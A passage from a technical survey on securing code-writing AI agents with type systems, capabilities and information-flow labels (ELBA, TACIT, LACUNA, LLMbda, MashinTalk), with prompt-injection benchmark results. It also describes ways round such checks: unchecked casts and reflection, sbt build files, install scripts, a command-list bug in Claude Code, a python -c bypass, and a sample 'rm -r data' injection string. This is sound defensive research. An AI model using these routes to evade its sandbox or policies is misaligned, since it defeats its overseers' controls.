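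The effect type alone would let the model pass an invented entry to `appendToBibFile`. `Trusted` prevents this because it is an *abstract type*, meaning only the library can construct its values. The model's code can get a `Trusted Bib` only from `dblpFetchBib`, which fetches it from DBLP.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 925 citations had the wrong authors, year or DOI, while an ordinary agent with a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The ordinary agent wrote out its citations itself, so the comparison measures the whole design and not just the type check. The types don't guarantee that the cited papers are relevant, since any entry in DBLP can become a `Trusted Bib`.

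### Unforgeable values as permissions

A *capability* is an unforgeable value that a program needs in order to perform a given effect. ELBA's file library uses capabilities of type `Path`, each of which gives access to one folder and its contents. Its reading function has the type `Path -> RIO String`, where `RIO` is another custom effect type. The programmer creates the first `Path`, named `root` here, and the model's code can only narrow it:

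```
readRIO (root // "input.txt")
```

`readRIO "/etc/passwd"` doesn't type-check because a string is not a `Path`. The expression `root // "../other"` does type-check, but it fails at run time because `//` works out the real location, following any links, and rejects any location outside the folder. The type checker ensures that the code has some permission, and the library checks at run time which files that permission covers.

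A program can store a capability or hide it inside a function, and an ordinary function type doesn't reveal this. *Capture checking*, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds the information to the type. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use it in TACIT, a system that type-checks and runs Scala code written by agents. If `f` is a file capability, then

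```
(s: String) => f.write(s)
```

has type `String ->{f} Unit`. The braces contain the *capture set*, which lists every capability the function might use. A function of type `String -> Unit`, without braces, is *pure*: it holds no capabilities. The compiler accepts a pure function where the program allows one that uses `f`, but not the other way round.

Capture sets also prevent code from keeping a permission for too long. TACIT grants access to files with a function whose type, slightly simplified, is

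```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

The sign `^` marks a capability that the compiler tracks. `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for one folder, passes it to a block of code, and cancels it when the block ends. An agent might try to keep the capability by returning a function that uses it:

```
val bad = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
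}
```

The compiler rejects this as follows:

1. The inner function uses `fs`, so its type is `() ->{fs} String`.
2. The block returns this function, so `T` would have to be that type.
3. `T` is also the type of `bad`, which exists outside the block, where `fs` has no meaning. No valid choice of `T` can therefore mention `fs`.
4. The pure type `() -> String` doesn't fit either, because the function does hold a capability.

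If the block returned the file's text instead, `T` would be `String` and the program would compile. In tests of TACIT, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from such a block, and the compiler rejected the code because each handle carried the capability.

Capture checking applies to permissions the same idea that refined environment classifiers use to prevent scope extrusion. Those classifiers reject a generator that stores code mentioning `x` in an outer cell, because the cell's type can't contain the label of a scope that doesn't exist yet when the cell is created.

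### Names in scope and contextual types

Zhao and colleagues describe the names in scope at a LACUNA hole as the agent's permissions. Well-typed code in the hole cannot use a file capability unless one is in scope. A program can therefore let an agent read a file during a call without giving it network access.

The scope plays much the same role as the variable list of a contextual type. Code of type `[read : string -> int] int` may use only `read` from the application. In LACUNA, a programmer could put the `agent` call in a separate function whose only parameter is `read`. The generated code could then use `read` and the program's top-level definitions, but not the caller's local variables.

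The main difference is that someone has to write a contextual type, whereas a scope can grow by accident. If a programmer defines an email capability for some other purpose above a hole, the code in the hole can use it too. ELBA is closer to contextual types here, because its `agent` function takes an explicit list of permitted definitions.

Capture sets can catch a mistake that the contextual type missed. In the earlier example, a programmer supplied `Sys.command` for `read` by mistake, and the checker accepted it because both have type `string -> int`. In Scala the type of `read` could be `String ->{db} Int`, where `db` is the capability for the stored data. A function that runs shell commands needs a different capability, so the compiler would reject the substitution.

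### Keeping secrets inside a wrapper

Limiting access is not enough when an agent legitimately needs both to read secret data and to communicate with the outside. Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares confidential contracts, which has to read the contracts and send prompts to a model on another company's servers. A sandbox that permits both operations can't prevent the agent from putting the text of a contract into a prompt.

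*Information-flow control* restricts where data can go after a program reads it. It can protect *confidentiality*, by keeping secrets from people who aren't allowed to see them, and *integrity*, by keeping untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions.

TACIT protects secrets with a wrapper type. When a program reads a file from a folder that the user has marked as classified, it gets a `Classified[String]` instead of a `String`. The agent has no function for removing the wrapper. It can only use the contents through `map`:

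```
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The arrow `->` means that `op` must be pure. If `out` is a file capability, the compiler treats two uses of `map` differently:

```
secret.map(s => s.length)                     // accepted
secret.map(s => { out.write(s); s.length })   // rejected
```

The first produces a `Classified[Int]`, so even the length of the secret stays wrapped. The second fails because its function has type `String ->{out} Int`, which is not pure. Printing inside `map` fails for the same reason.

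The wrapper also stops code from leaking a secret indirectly, by acting differently depending on its value. For example, an agent might try to send a message only if a salary is above some amount. Comparing the salary inside `map` gives a `Classified[Boolean]`, but Scala's `if` requires a plain `Boolean`, so the code can't use the result to decide whether to send the message. An exception could reveal the same fact, so TACIT catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which it can keep inside the wrapper.

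Agents can still do useful work with the secret. TACIT offers a second model that the user trusts, such as one running on the user's own computer, which can read a wrapped contract and return a wrapped summary. If the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text, but the agent's own model receives only `Classified(****)`. The wrapped value stays available in later turns of the conversation, but the file capability does not.

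An agent has to write the function it passes to `map` before anyone knows what the secret contains. LACUNA removes this limitation by letting the function call a trusted local model, which can read the secret when writing code. The compiler still requires that code to be pure.

### Labels that the program checks as it runs

ELBA can use LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. LIO attaches labels to data and keeps a *current label* for the running computation, which records everything the computation has read so far. Zhou and colleagues give this example:

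```
badWrite = do
  content <- httpGet "http://phony.com/data"
  writeToUser content
```

The program type-checks, but LIO stops it with an error at `writeToUser`. After the first step, the current label records that `phony.com` has influenced the computation, and `writeToUser` requires a computation free of such influence. The type checker ensures that the generated code uses only operations that perform these label checks.

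After a computation reads untrusted data, the current label restricts everything else it does. LIO therefore provides `toLabeled`, which runs part of a program separately and returns a sealed result. A sub-agent run this way could read a web page and draft a message. The main agent can then pass the sealed message, without reading it or changing its own label, to a sending function that checks the label.

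Labels become imprecise when data passes through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem. If a prompt combines text from several sources, nobody can tell which of them influenced the reply, so a system has to give the reply all their labels. An answer based on one public sentence would count as secret if the prompt also contained a secret document.

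### LLMbda and its noninterference theorem

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, do without a type checker. Their language, LLMbda, is an untyped lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, extended with operations for prompting a model. Every value has a label while the program runs. In their simplest examples, a label can contain `U` for untrusted, `S` for secret, both or neither. The interpreter follows these rules:

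- Combining values combines their labels.
- If a labeled value determines which code runs next, everything that code produces gets the label too. The interpreter keeps track of this in a *program-counter label*.
- A conversation with a model has the labels of all messages sent in it.
- When the model replies with code, the interpreter runs it with the conversation's label as the program-counter label.

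Suppose a model reads an untrusted email and then writes code that computes an account number. The number gets the untrusted label `U`, however the code computes it. If the payment function starts by asserting that its arguments are trusted, the assertion fails and the program stops before making the payment.

Garby and colleagues show why labels need care with a short program much like this one, in which `@` sends a prompt and returns the reply:

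```
let rich = true in
let _ = @"The answer is 0" in
let _ = if ["S"]:rich then @"The answer is now 1" else () in
@"What is the answer?"
```

The label `S` marks `rich` as secret. LLMbda stops the program before the third line sends its message, because the decision to send it depends on a secret and the conversation is public. Labelling the conversation as secret when the program sends the message would not be enough. If `rich` were false, the program would send nothing, the conversation would stay public, and anyone who saw the reply `0` would know that `rich` was false.

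Garby and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in CaMeL, an earlier defense against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan in a restricted form of Python before it sees any untrusted data, and a custom interpreter runs the plan and tracks its data. The interpreter changed a variable's label only when it executed an assignment, so a skipped assignment could reveal a secret.

Their main theorem states that LLMbda has *noninterference*. Take an observer who may see only data with certain labels, and two starting points that differ only in data the observer may not see. Models reply at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ(r) be the probability that the first run ends with the visible result r, and ν(r) the same for the second run. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run can go on forever or stop at a failed check. The theorem says that there are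 numbers ω(r), with a total of at most 1, such that

```
μ(r) ≤ ω(r)   and   ν(r) ≤ ω(r)   for every r
```

If both programs always finish, μ and ν each add up to 1. Both must then equal ω, so the observer sees the same probabilities whatever the secret is. If each program fails to finish 10% of the time, the probability of any visible result can differ between them by at most 10 percentage points.

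The theorem covers code that a model writes during the run, and it holds regardless of what the model replies. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and the proof is about the same Lean interpreter that runs their agents. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues' argument for ELBA starts from properties already established for Haskell.

Run-time labels catch a violation only when the program reaches it, so LLMbda may stop a program that has already made one of two payments. A type checker rejects a bad snippet before it starts.

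### Tests against attacks

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. They ran each model through these 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text.

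| Model | Trials without a leak, wrapped | Trials without a leak, plain text | Ordinary tasks completed, wrapped | Ordinary tasks completed, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 | 129 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 | 120 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

With plain text, MiniMax gave away secrets in 8 of the 11 direct requests, and Claude in 2. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Since the type system is supposed to make leaks impossible, the wrapper result mainly tests whether the implementation works as designed. Claude's lower completion rate with plain text may come from the setup, because Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

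AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which attackers place instructions in the data that an agent reads while it handles simulated banking, office, chat and travel tasks. TACIT blocked all 963 attacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and all but one with o4-mini. In the one exception, the agent booked the correct hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which counts as a successful attack under the benchmark's rules.

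LACUNA did slightly worse on nearly the same attacks. Seven of 949 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 949 with o4-mini. The compiler can't stop an attacker from persuading the model to misuse a capability that the task needs, and Zhao and colleagues consider the results consistent with this known limit of their method.

Newer models make such benchmarks less informative. When Zhou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's chat tasks with four recent models, the models resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack even without any policy, so the researchers simulated a worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received data containing an attack, they replaced its whole prompt with that data, which made the sub-agent carry out the attacker's instructions. They ran the 105 combinations seven times, for a total of 735 attacks per model.

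| Model | Attacks resisted, with policies | Attacks resisted, without | Tasks completed, with policies | Tasks completed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT-5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The policies stopped every attack. The benchmark originally counted 29 of the 2,940 protected runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a certain web address, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 by hand and found that opening the address had done no harm.

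This test provides stronger evidence than the ordinary benchmark because its result doesn't depend on the models detecting an attack. But it covers only one set of simulated tools, and only the actions that the policies forbid.

### What protection costs

ELBA's policies reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%. Even without any attack, the agents completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policies on, compared with 14 to 18 with them off. CaMeL completed only 4 to 6 with its policies on, but ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL.

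Protecting integrity can block useful work because agents often have good reasons to act on what they read. For example, a user may want an agent to follow the instructions in a technical manual. A label shows that the manual came from outside, but not whether its instructions are harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from a known source could justify less restrictive labels.

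LLMbda lets a program make exceptions with `endorse`, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. This is reasonably safe if the data can take only a few values. Suppose a model sorts an untrusted email into one of eight fixed categories, and the program endorses the category. An attacker can then influence the choice of category, which carries three bits of information, but can't insert any text. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data can't reveal secrets, regardless of its effect on integrity.

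Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, was tested on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and 9 attacks. It first runs its plan on simulated data, so that most programming mistakes appear before it touches the real account. Testing three models with three repetitions gave 1,296 runs under attack, of which two failed. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file because the user's task required it.

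When Garby and colleagues removed `endorse`, no attack succeeded against the two models they retested, but the agent completed fewer tasks. When there was no attack, the number of tasks completed fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. No labeling scheme can distinguish an honest file from a forged one if both come from the same untrusted source.

The figure of two in 1,296 also makes the labels look more effective than the test can show. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan written before the agent read the data. Labels could make a difference only in the other 47 combinations, or 423 runs, where the failure rate was still only about 0.5%.

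TACIT lowered scores much less, if at all, on ordinary work. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, Odersky and colleagues compared agents that wrote Scala for TACIT with agents that called tools directly. Averaged over ten runs, the Scala agents scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with all three models. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without, a difference of about five problems. None of these tasks contained classified data, so the scores measure the effect of writing capability-checked Scala, not the effect of protecting secrets.

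TACIT's τ²-bench result is surprising after LACUNA's 14-point loss with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same benchmark. Agents in both experiments wrote Scala that had to pass a type check, so neither the language nor the check can fully explain the difference. The experiments used different models, and LACUNA's ran with reasoning mode turned off. TACIT's compiler also rejected a far smaller share of snippets, at most 7.9% for any model and domain, compared with 22.4% of DeepSeek's retail code in LACUNA.

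### What the guarantees depend on

Capture checking works only if code can't hide a capability from the compiler, which full Scala allows. An unchecked cast could give the function in `bad` the pure type `() -> String`, and the compiler would then let the function leave the block. Code could also use *reflection*, which lets a program find functions by name while it runs, to reach a file operation without any capability.

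Agents have to write in a safe subset of the language. Scala's *Safe Mode*, a compiler setting intended for this purpose, forbids unchecked casts and reflection and lets generated code use a global function only if that function is itself safe. Safe Haskell provides a similar subset for ELBA. Zhao and colleagues advise treating a LACUNA snippet as ordinary untrusted code if Safe Mode is off.

Library authors sometimes need the forbidden features, for example to store earlier results in a hidden cache. They can mark a module as safe, and the compiler accepts that claim without checking it. A mistake in such a module could give every agent a way around the checks. TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines, which is short enough for a careful review.

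Users also have to trust the compiler. According to Scala's documentation, capture checking is still "highly experimental and unstable". Machine-checked proofs cover its basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues say a further proof is needed to show that safe mode provides its intended guarantees. LLMbda has a verified interpreter, but its theorem assumes that all data sources and tools are part of the program. The banking test met this assumption because the bank was simulated.

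Some leaks remain possible even if all of this software is correct. A pure function inside `map` could run longer for some secrets than for others, and an agent that measured the time would learn something about the secret. TACIT doesn't prevent this, and LLMbda's theorem similarly doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program stops or runs forever. The types also don't cover external programs that generated code starts.

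The developer must also grant only the permissions the task needs. The compiler enforces the permissions at a hole but can't check whether they are too broad. If an agent that has to pay a landlord is given a general function for sending money, a misled model can pay anyone. A function that can pay only the landlord's account, and only up to the monthly rent, would leave an attacker far less to gain.

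## Agents that write programs that write programs

The checks described so far apply to code that a model writes directly. Agents also write generators and run them to get the code they need, but the best-documented examples build that code as strings, so type-checking the generator guarantees nothing about its output.

### Generators for unfamiliar languages

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents programming tasks in four deliberately strange languages. One of them, Brainfuck, has eight commands, each a single character, and works on a row of cells that hold numbers from 0 to 255. It has no variables or functions, and a program has to read and print numbers digit by digit.

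Each agent worked through the same 80 short tasks, such as sorting a list or finding a greatest common divisor, in every language. It could edit files and run programs without limit. It had three submissions per task, and a task counted as solved only if one submission passed all six hidden tests. The six agents score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary software problems, but they solved between 4 and 79 of the 80 tasks in Brainfuck.

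The instructions didn't mention generators, but the two strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs that wrote the Brainfuck. A very small generator of this kind is

```
def show(text):
    return "".join("[-]" + "+" * ord(c) + "." for c in text)
```

For each character, the generator emits the Brainfuck code `[-]`, which sets the current cell to zero, then as many plus signs as the character's numeric code, and then a dot, which prints the cell. The program it writes for `Hi` is 185 characters long. On one task, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed the hidden tests, then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500 bytes of output passed. In Python, an agent can name a cell and reuse the code for an addition, so it doesn't have to remember where every number is while it edits, as it would in Brainfuck.

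Sharma and colleagues also made both agents write Brainfuck directly and tried generators in two other languages. The table gives the number of Brainfuck tasks solved out of 80.

| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| With a Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| With a Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
| Directly | 27 | 29 |

The agents that wrote directly also lost access to the shell, which they could have used to script their own tests. This may account for part of the drop.

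The researchers then tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. Written advice barely helped, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck tasks and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. When the researchers added a small library of Python functions for building Brainfuck, with no solutions in it, Sonnet solved 64 tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. If typed staging works the same way, a tested library of code-building functions would help agents more than instructions about brackets and escapes.

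Models can also write programs that change existing code. In *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms* (2024), a model takes a few examples of code before and after a change and writes a program that makes the same change elsewhere. *SPELL* (2026) describes an agent that writes and refines a migration script, testing it by running the code the script produces.

A generator written in Rust represents a Brainfuck program as a string, so Rust's strict type checker doesn't check the generated code. A code type would add little, because the only error a Brainfuck compiler can report is an unmatched bracket. A code type can add more when the target language has types of its own.

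### One generator for thousands of scripts

Suppose a company asks an agent for a billing script for each of its 5,000 customers. The agent writes this generator in OCaml:

```
let script c =
  "fun units -> (\"" ^ c.name ^ "\", units * "
  ^ string_of_int c.price
  ^ (if c.vip then " - discount" else "") ^ ")"
```

For Ada, who pays 5 per unit, the output is `fun units -> ("Ada", units * 5)`, which returns her name and the amount she owes. For a VIP customer, the output uses an undeclared name, `discount`. If the agent tests the generator only on ordinary customers, it will miss this error.

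Compiling every script would catch this mistake, but not the next one. A customer could register under the name

```
", Sys.command "rm -r data"); ("
```

and the generator would produce

```
fun units -> ("", Sys.command "rm -r data"); ("", units * 5)
```

This OCaml function has the expected type, `int -> string * int`, and the compiler accepts it with a warning, but running it deletes a directory.

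The same generator in MetaOCaml, with the same undeclared variable, is

```
let script c =
  let name = c.name and price = c.price in
  .<fun units ->
      (name, .~(if c.vip then .<units * price - discount>.
                else .<units * price>.))>.
```

MetaOCaml rejects this definition even if the company has no VIP customers yet. Once the agent replaces `discount` with a number, say 10, the generator has type `customer -> (int -> string * int) code`, and the staging theorem covers the scripts it generates for all present and future customers. The malicious name is now harmless because it enters the script as a string value, not as text to parse. A generator that builds syntax trees would also prevent this attack, even without code types.

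Type-checking the generator reveals type errors before any script exists, and new customers need no new check. These benefits matter more than avoiding the work of compiling 5,000 small scripts, which a computer can do quickly. A person can also review the generator's five lines, but nobody will read all the scripts. However, if the agent writes `+ 10` instead of `- 10`, the generator still type-checks and its scripts overcharge every VIP customer.

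LACUNA could in principle combine this with a typed hole. The model can fill a hole with a function, which the compiler checks once and the program can then call many times without calling the model again. Zhao and colleagues show this with a function that converts numbers to Roman numerals. If the hole required a function from customers to strings, the compiler would check only the generator, but if the function had to return a code type, the check would cover the generated scripts too. None of their examples uses a code type.

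### What the agent would have to write

As Li and colleagues note, typed quotation is available in Haskell, Scala and OCaml. To use it, an agent has to keep track of levels, give all branches of a generator the same code type and keep variables in scope when it uses side effects. It also has to know some idioms. *Fail Faster* (2025) introduces one that specialists call "The Trick", `.<fun x -> .~(f .<x>.)>.`, which turns a function on code into the code of a function.

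There seems to be no published experiment in which agents write typed staged generators, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 passed 42% of its tasks in Haskell, 52% in Scala, and more in Java, and that models often wrote functional code with syntax or type errors. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) is more favorable, grading the best of nine models B+/B. The stronger models that used ELBA rarely failed to produce well-typed Haskell, but those programs contained no quotations.

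Another relevant skill is writing code that works beyond the examples given. *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (2026) tested three models on writing reusable rules for changing programs. The rules were mostly valid but tended to be too specific, with fixed text where a variable belonged. A type checker would accept a generator with this fault. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) finds that good studies of models writing code-transforming programs for compilers are still scarce.

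A direct test would have the same agents write both string-building and staged generators for the same tasks. It would measure how many faulty programs each generator produces on new inputs and how often an agent fails to write any generator that type-checks.

### Agent calls inside generated code

Agents often can't plan a whole task in advance, because later steps depend on what earlier ones find. ELBA and LACUNA therefore let generated code contain further `agent` calls. In ELBA's bibliography example, the model might write

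```
do hits <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   bib  <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
   agent bibLib ("First search result: " ++ show bib)
```

The last line starts a sub-agent, which sees the search result and decides whether to save the entry or search again. Because the call is part of a `BibIO` program, Haskell infers the type `BibIO ()` for the sub-agent's code. The parent can set a stricter limit. For example, if it asks for a `String`, the sub-agent's code can't use any tools. The parent can't relax the limit by asking for `IO ()`, for the same reason that its own code can't call `writeFile`.

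Zhou and colleagues mention a policy of giving each customer a separate sub-agent that can access only that customer's data, which would suit the billing example. With ELBA's file library, a parent agent could ask each sub-agent for a function of type `Path -> RIO ()` and apply the one written for Ada to `root // "ada"`. That function can then reach only Ada's folder, because the sub-agent can't construct a `Path` to anywhere else.

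A sub-agent in ELBA may use the same library functions as its parent, but it receives only a task and a string of data, not the parent's variables. In LACUNA, a nested call sees more than its parent did. Suppose the model answers a request for a report with

```
val findings = topics.map(topic =>
  agent[String](s"Research: $topic"))
agent[String]("Generate a report from the findings")
```

The last call can use `findings`, which didn't exist when the outer call began. With capture checking and Safe Mode enabled, the outer snippet can pass on or narrow its capabilities but can't forge new ones. It can also hide its local variables from a sub-agent by calling a top-level function that contains the `agent` call. Odersky and colleagues describe a similar scheme for TACIT, in which the compiler would limit a sub-agent to a subset of its parent's capabilities, but they have not yet evaluated it.

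Types don't limit how deeply calls can nest. If an `agent` call must return an `Int`, the model can reply with another `agent` call that must return an `Int`. That reply is well-typed, and the model can answer each new call the same way forever. ELBA's instructions forbid forwarding the whole problem like this, but the type checker can't enforce them. LACUNA counts the nested calls and throws an exception at a limit the user can set (128 in the BrowseComp-Plus test). A limit that is too low will stop a long task that was making progress.

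Limiting the depth doesn't necessarily keep the number of calls small. If every call makes two more, 20 levels contain about a million calls. The BrowseComp-Plus test also had a time limit of ten minutes per question.

Each nested call also adds a stage to the program, and the compiler can check that stage only after the model has written it. DeepSeek's agent averaged 5.9 rounds per question on BrowseComp-Plus, so programs with several such stages are common.

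### Making run a privileged operation

MetaOCaml's `run` checks whether code is closed, but not what the code may do. McCann (2026), in *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems*, argues that running generated code is a side effect, because it turns data that can't do anything into a program that can call models, write files and spend money. McCann concludes that a language should control it like any other side effect.

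McCann works for Mashin, Inc., the company behind the language in the paper, and so has a commercial interest in the proposal. The language, MashinTalk, is for AI workflows. A quoted program in MashinTalk is a tree of data called a *form*. Programs can read, change and combine forms freely, but only the runtime system can turn one into a running program. McCann calls this step *materialization*. The rule for approving it, slightly simplified, is

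```
 inspect(f) = ok      capabilities(f) ⊆ σ
-------------------------------------------   (approve)
  materialize(f) produces a running program
```

Here σ is the set of capabilities that the requesting program holds, and ⊆ means "is a subset of". The system finds the capabilities a form needs by going through its steps and collecting those with side effects. If an agent that can only read the customer database generates a script that sends email, the system does not run the script. If the system also gives each new program only the capabilities its form needs, no chain of programs that generate programs can gain capabilities.

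The inspection also covers properties that types usually don't, such as which models the program may call and its estimated cost. In McCann's example, a program that classifies text reads its own form. If its confidence falls below 0.7, it proposes a new version of itself that uses a stronger model. The system checks the proposal before accepting it and records the difference between the two versions.

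The paper's main theorem is that no sequence of operations on forms can start a program without this approval. The proof is short:

1. Operations on forms have no side effects, so they never send a request to the runtime system.
2. Starting a program requires such a request.
3. Every request goes through the approval system.

All three steps rely on properties that McCann assumes the system has. One is that programs have no operation that turns a form directly into a running program, and another is that every such change goes through the approval system. Together these assumptions nearly amount to the theorem, so the main question is whether they hold for the real system.

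The evidence for that is weaker. McCann checked the theorem in Rocq, but the paper doesn't prove that the implementation, about 1,000 lines of Elixir, matches the formal model. McCann reports 51 passing unit tests. He also states that Elixir has no run-time `eval`, but its standard library includes `Code.eval_string`, so the guarantee depends on MashinTalk programs being unable to reach that function. The formal rules also neither approve nor reject a form that passes inspection but needs a capability the caller lacks. The paper's theorem counts are inconsistent as well, with a stated total of 26, a list of six and then a reference to "the remaining 41".

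McCann acknowledges that the system guarantees that an inspection happens but not that the policy is good, and that the design may not carry over to general-purpose languages. The paper also cites Rice's theorem in calling structural inspection the strongest analysis that an algorithm can always complete. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide exactly which programs have a given nontrivial behavior. But an algorithm can still guarantee that every program it accepts has the behavior if it is allowed to reject some others that also have it, as type checkers do.

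The subset rule doesn't depend on these details. ELBA and LACUNA enforce a similar rule through types and scope, and McCann's version also records every decision.

### Where the type checker can't follow

All these systems control code in one language, and that control ends when the code starts another program. TACIT lets an agent launch other programs, but only from a list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the types don't restrict these programs once they are running, so the list is the only protection left. They recommend permitting only specific commands, such as `git diff` or Scala's build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

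Even a short list of allowed commands can leave a way around TACIT's restrictions. An `sbt` build file is Scala code, and `sbt` doesn't compile it under those restrictions, so an agent that can edit the file and run `sbt` can run any code. Installing a package carries a similar risk, because many package managers run scripts from the package during installation.

Rules that examine the text of a command are weaker still. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report from March 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When several commands were joined with `&&`, Claude Code compared only the first with its list of forbidden commands. A rule against reading a file can also miss

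```
python -c "open('denied.txt').read()"
```

because the forbidden action is inside a Python program that the rule doesn't interpret.

The same problem arises if the 5,000 customers need shell scripts instead of OCaml functions. MetaOCaml's brackets can quote only OCaml, so the generator has to build the scripts as text. MetaHaskell can type-check fragments of another language, but only after someone has written a plug-in for that language.

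Generated code can also escape its limits after the agent has finished. Suppose ELBA allows an agent to write files in one folder, and the agent saves a shell script there. This obeys the policy, but if a scheduled job later runs the script, it runs with all of that job's permissions.

An operating-system sandbox works for programs in any language. It could run each customer's script in a separate process that can open only that customer's folder and connect only to the billing server. But its rules cover files and network connections, so it can't check whether the script sends the server the right amount.
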